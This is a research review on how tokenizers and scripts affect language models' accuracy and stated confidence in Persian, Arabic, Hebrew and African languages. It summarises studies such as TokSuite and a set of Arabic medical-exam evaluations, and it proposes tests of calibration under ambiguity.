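Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) found in *TokSuite* that small language models do much worse on questions when vowel marks are added, even though the marks only add information and should make a question no harder for a human reader. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenizers, on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian text. Persian uses the Arabic script and, like Arabic, leaves out most short vowels.

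The test had 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as which city is the capital of France. Native speakers translated the questions and then altered them in ways that real users might. The team reported the loss relative to each model's original accuracy:

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) / original accuracy

Adding vowel marks to the Persian questions reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 41%, from 78% to roughly 46%. Guessing would give 25%.

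| Tokenizer | How it splits text | Tokens per Persian word, without marks | Relative drop with vowel marks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenMonster | Learns its own boundaries | 7.74 | 21 |
| Qwen3 | Letters only | 2.45 | 41 |
| GPT-2 | Letters only | 4.91 | 42 |
| ByT5 | Reads single bytes | 7.72 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | Letters and marks | 1.93 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 | Letters only | 1.94 | 60 |

The rarity of marked text in training data is a more likely main cause than the letters-only rule, though the choice of tokenizer makes the loss larger or smaller. If the rule were the main cause, the models with GPT-4o's and ByT5's tokenizers should have done better than the rest, and they did not. With so few questions, small differences between tokenizers mean little.

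Altıntaş and colleagues also tested released models, which have had far more training. For these models, they pooled the results for Persian vowel marks with those for tone marks on Chinese written in Latin letters. The drop was 23% for Qwen3 14B and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B, so more training doesn't reliably solve the problem.

Changes that a reader would hardly notice also caused errors. Accuracy fell by 43% when the Persian questions were typed on an Arabic keyboard, which lacks some Persian letters and has different codes for others that look almost the same. Misplaced invisible characters, which Persian normally uses to control how letters join, lowered accuracy by 24%. A calibration test in Persian could therefore give different results depending on how someone typed the questions.

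### Tokens per word and accuracy

Models tend to score lower in languages that need more tokens per word. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on exam questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. For each of the 50 combinations of model and subject, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downward. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word.

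The same languages appear in all 50 results, so the results are less independent than they look. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem, which is that when a language has little training text, its token count is high and models also learn it poorly. The downward slopes would therefore appear even if token counts had no effect. Most of these languages also use Latin letters, so the study provides evidence about token counts rather than about non-Latin scripts.

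Two comparisons suggest that the token count does not determine the loss. The gap between English and the African languages was 34.4 points for DeepSeek V3 but 22.9 for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The link between token count and loss was weakest in Global Facts, the subject closest to plain factual recall, where none of the ten slopes remained significant after the correction.

The *TokSuite* models allow a better-controlled comparison, because they were all trained on the same mix of languages. Their tokenizers range from 1.36 to 7.74 tokens per Persian word. On the unaltered Persian questions, the correlation between token count and accuracy is only about −0.3, and it disappears when TokenMonster is left out. The model with ByT5's tokenizer got 78% right, exactly the average, although it was trained on only about a fifth as much text as the model with the most efficient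 tokenizer. These results are only weak evidence that token counts don't matter, because the team chose questions that most of the models could answer.

Some researchers have tried to help models by designing tokenizers that split Arabic words at meaningful boundaries, such as between a prefix and a stem. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tokenizers are associated with better command of Arabic word formation. Seven models received a root and a pattern and had to produce the resulting word. Some of the roots were invented, so that models could not answer those from memory. The table shows six of the models.

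| Model | Tokens per Arabic word | Meaningful parts kept whole (%) | Correct, real roots (%) | Correct, invented roots (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 56 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 33 | 95 | 92 |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 84 | 67 | 20 |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 49 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 53 | 43 | 30 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 43 | 26 | 10 |

Alakeel and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer that matches Arabic word structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for generating Arabic words correctly. GPT-4 split Arabic words the most but still came second. ALLaM's tokenizer kept the most word parts whole, mainly because it rarely splits words, but the model failed on most of the invented roots.

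The conclusion holds as a description of these models. But Alakeel and colleagues point out that the two GPT models also differ from the others in training and in how well they follow instructions. A better tokenizer might still help if everything else stayed the same.

### Medical exams in Arabic and English

Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, measured token counts and stated confidence. They took multiple-choice questions from medical exams originally written in Arabic and translated them into English with Google Translate, without checking the translations. Translation errors would lower the English scores, so the true gap between the languages may be larger than measured. The instructions to the models were in English for both versions, because Arabic instructions had given worse results in early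 trials.

| Model | Tokens per word, Arabic / English | Accuracy in Arabic (%) | Accuracy in English (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.39 / 1.52 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.06 / 1.56 | 50.3 | 57.8 | 7.5 |
| Meditron 3 70B | 2.45 / 1.60 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.42 / 1.60 | 42.1 | 57.6 | 15.5 |
| Med42 70B | 2.42 / 1.60 | 33.6 | 53.2 | 19.6 |

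A sixth model, Google's MedGemma, had a gap of 3.1 points.

Arabic took about 2.4 tokens per word in most of these models, and English took about 1.5 to 1.6. This difference can't explain why some models lose much more accuracy in Arabic than others. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits Arabic almost as finely as Llama's, but DeepSeek did nearly as well in Arabic as in English. Meditron and Med42 are medical versions of Llama models with nearly the same token counts, but Meditron's accuracy was 8 points lower in Arabic than in English and Med42's was 20 points lower. Abouzahir and colleagues also conclude that tokenization alone does not explain the losses.

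The results suggest that tokenization makes long questions harder. In DeepSeek and Med42, the two models examined more closely, accuracy fell as the Arabic questions got longer but stayed more stable in English. Longer questions use more tokens in Arabic, but they also contain more Arabic grammar and vocabulary to misread, and the study does not separate these causes.

DeepSeek and Med42 also did worse in Arabic when they had to copy out the text of the right option instead of giving its letter. Their answers resembled the correct text less in Arabic than in English, by 6 points for DeepSeek and 11 for Med42. These gaps are not directly comparable with the gaps for letter answers, which measure accuracy rather than similarity of wording. The test's limit of 15 tokens per answer may have caused part of the difference between the languages, because 15 tokens are enough for about ten words in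 English but only six in Arabic. Longer Arabic options would have been cut off even if the model had chosen correctly.

In the confidence test, the models stated their confidence as a percentage and then gave a letter as their answer. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English, so higher confidence went with lower accuracy in both languages. Abouzahir and colleagues warn against treating stated confidence as a sign that an answer is correct.

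How bad this is depends on what the correlation compares, which the text does not define. If it compares individual answers, −0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.2, and a user would do better to trust the answers the model was least sure of. This reading seems unlikely, because other studies of stated confidence have found AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.7. If it compares whole models or groups of answers, it might mean only that weaker models state higher confidence, which would be little evidence of whether any one model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

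On either reading, the result was nearly the same in both languages, although Arabic words took about 50% more tokens. Nothing in the study suggests that splitting Arabic words into more tokens made stated confidence much less reliable. However, the study did not test this directly, for example by comparing questions whose key terms take few tokens with those whose key terms take many.

Asking for a short explanation before the answer didn't help much. It raised Llama's accuracy in Arabic from 42% to 46%, but lowered DeepSeek's in English from 63% to 46% and Meditron's by more than 20 points in both languages. Abouzahir and colleagues report that models often explained the medicine correctly and then picked the wrong letter. If so, the accuracy scores understate the models' medical knowledge. But in one of the two printed examples, the explanation was wrong too. The model wrote that a certain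 tissue surrounds the spermatic cord and chose the matching option, when the right answer was the perineum.

### How tokenization could affect honesty

Tokenization might affect honesty by weakening recall. To write a foreign name in Devanagari, a model may have to produce five or six tokens in the right order, and an error in any of them gives a different name. Goldman and colleagues' finding that facts transfer more easily between languages with the same script is compatible with this, since many of their answers were names. Weaker recall makes a model less honest only if its confidence stays the same. Lundin and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues measured accuracy in their studies of token counts, so their results don't show whether confidence also fell.

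Token counts can also distort the measurement of confidence. Xue and colleagues corrected for answer length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can overcorrect. Once a model has written the start of a name, the rest is often almost certain, and these easy tokens raise the average. If a model gives the same name a 40% chance in two languages, its confidence score will be higher in the language that splits the name into more tokens.

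| The name takes | Token probabilities | Whole answer | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Five tokens | 0.40, then 0.99 four times | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The model is equally unsure in both cases, but the corrected figure makes it look very confident in the language that needs five tokens. If names in one language also vary in length, the longer ones will get higher confidence just because they are longer, which also lowers AUROC.

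Spelling variants can make a model's confidence look lower than it is. Arabic has several forms of the letter *alif*, and writers often use them interchangeably, so the name Ahmad has two common spellings. If a model gives one spelling a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.4, the name has a total probability of 0.9, but neither spelling gets more than 0.5. Researchers can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all acceptable spellings.

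Developers could instead convert every variant to plain *alif* before tokenization. In *AraToken*, Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov (2025) found that converting *alif* and other variable characters reduced tokens per word from 1.31 to 1.20. But a small Qwen3 model then learned Arabic less well, with a prediction loss of 3.03, compared with 2.43 when they kept the *alif* variants. They suggest that the variants help to tell words apart. The two losses are not strictly comparable, because changing the spelling also changes the tokens the model has to predict.

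Neither distortion explains the calibration gaps that Zhou and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests. They measured the probability of an answer letter, which is a single short token whatever the question's language. The letters-only splitting rule is also a poor explanation. It breaks up Hindi and leaves ordinary Arabic almost untouched, yet Llama 3.1's AUROC was almost the same in the two languages (0.62 and 0.61) and its calibration error was higher in Arabic.

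Ambiguity is the route most closely tied to honesty, because a model can mislead someone without getting any fact wrong. Suppose a user asks in Hebrew where to find a good *spr*, which could mean a book or a barber, and nothing else in the sentence settles which. A model that lists bookshops without mentioning the other meaning presents a guess as an answer. An honest reply would cover both meanings or ask which one the user meant. If 70% of people who ask this question want a book, the model should be no more than 70% confident that this user wants one.

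*Arabic Text Diacritization In The Age Of Transfer Learning* (2024) states that models such as ChatGPT often struggle with the ambiguity of unmarked Arabic, but does not test this. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that missing vowels alone do not ruin calibration. Llama 3.1 was about as accurate in Hebrew as in Persian, which also omits short vowels, but its calibration error was twice as high in Hebrew, so something else must account for the difference. Their questions were about supplied passages, which usually provide enough context to identify each word.

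A direct test would use short questions, each with an ambiguous word that a single vowel mark can clarify. Researchers would ask each question without the mark, with it, and with an unambiguous synonym replacing the word. If a model is as confident in the unmarked version as in the synonym version, it has not detected the ambiguity. The synonym is necessary because the marks themselves can confuse a model, as the Persian results show. A model that did badly on the marked version might have detected the ambiguity but failed to read the mark.

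Researchers could test the effect of token counts on calibration with the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues released, which differ only in their tokenizers. Measuring each model's calibration error and AUROC on several hundred Persian questions would show whether confidence becomes less reliable as words break into more tokens. These models have not been trained as assistants, so the test could not show whether they would say "I don't know". Testing that would require giving all 14 the same abstention training in English and then questioning them in Persian.
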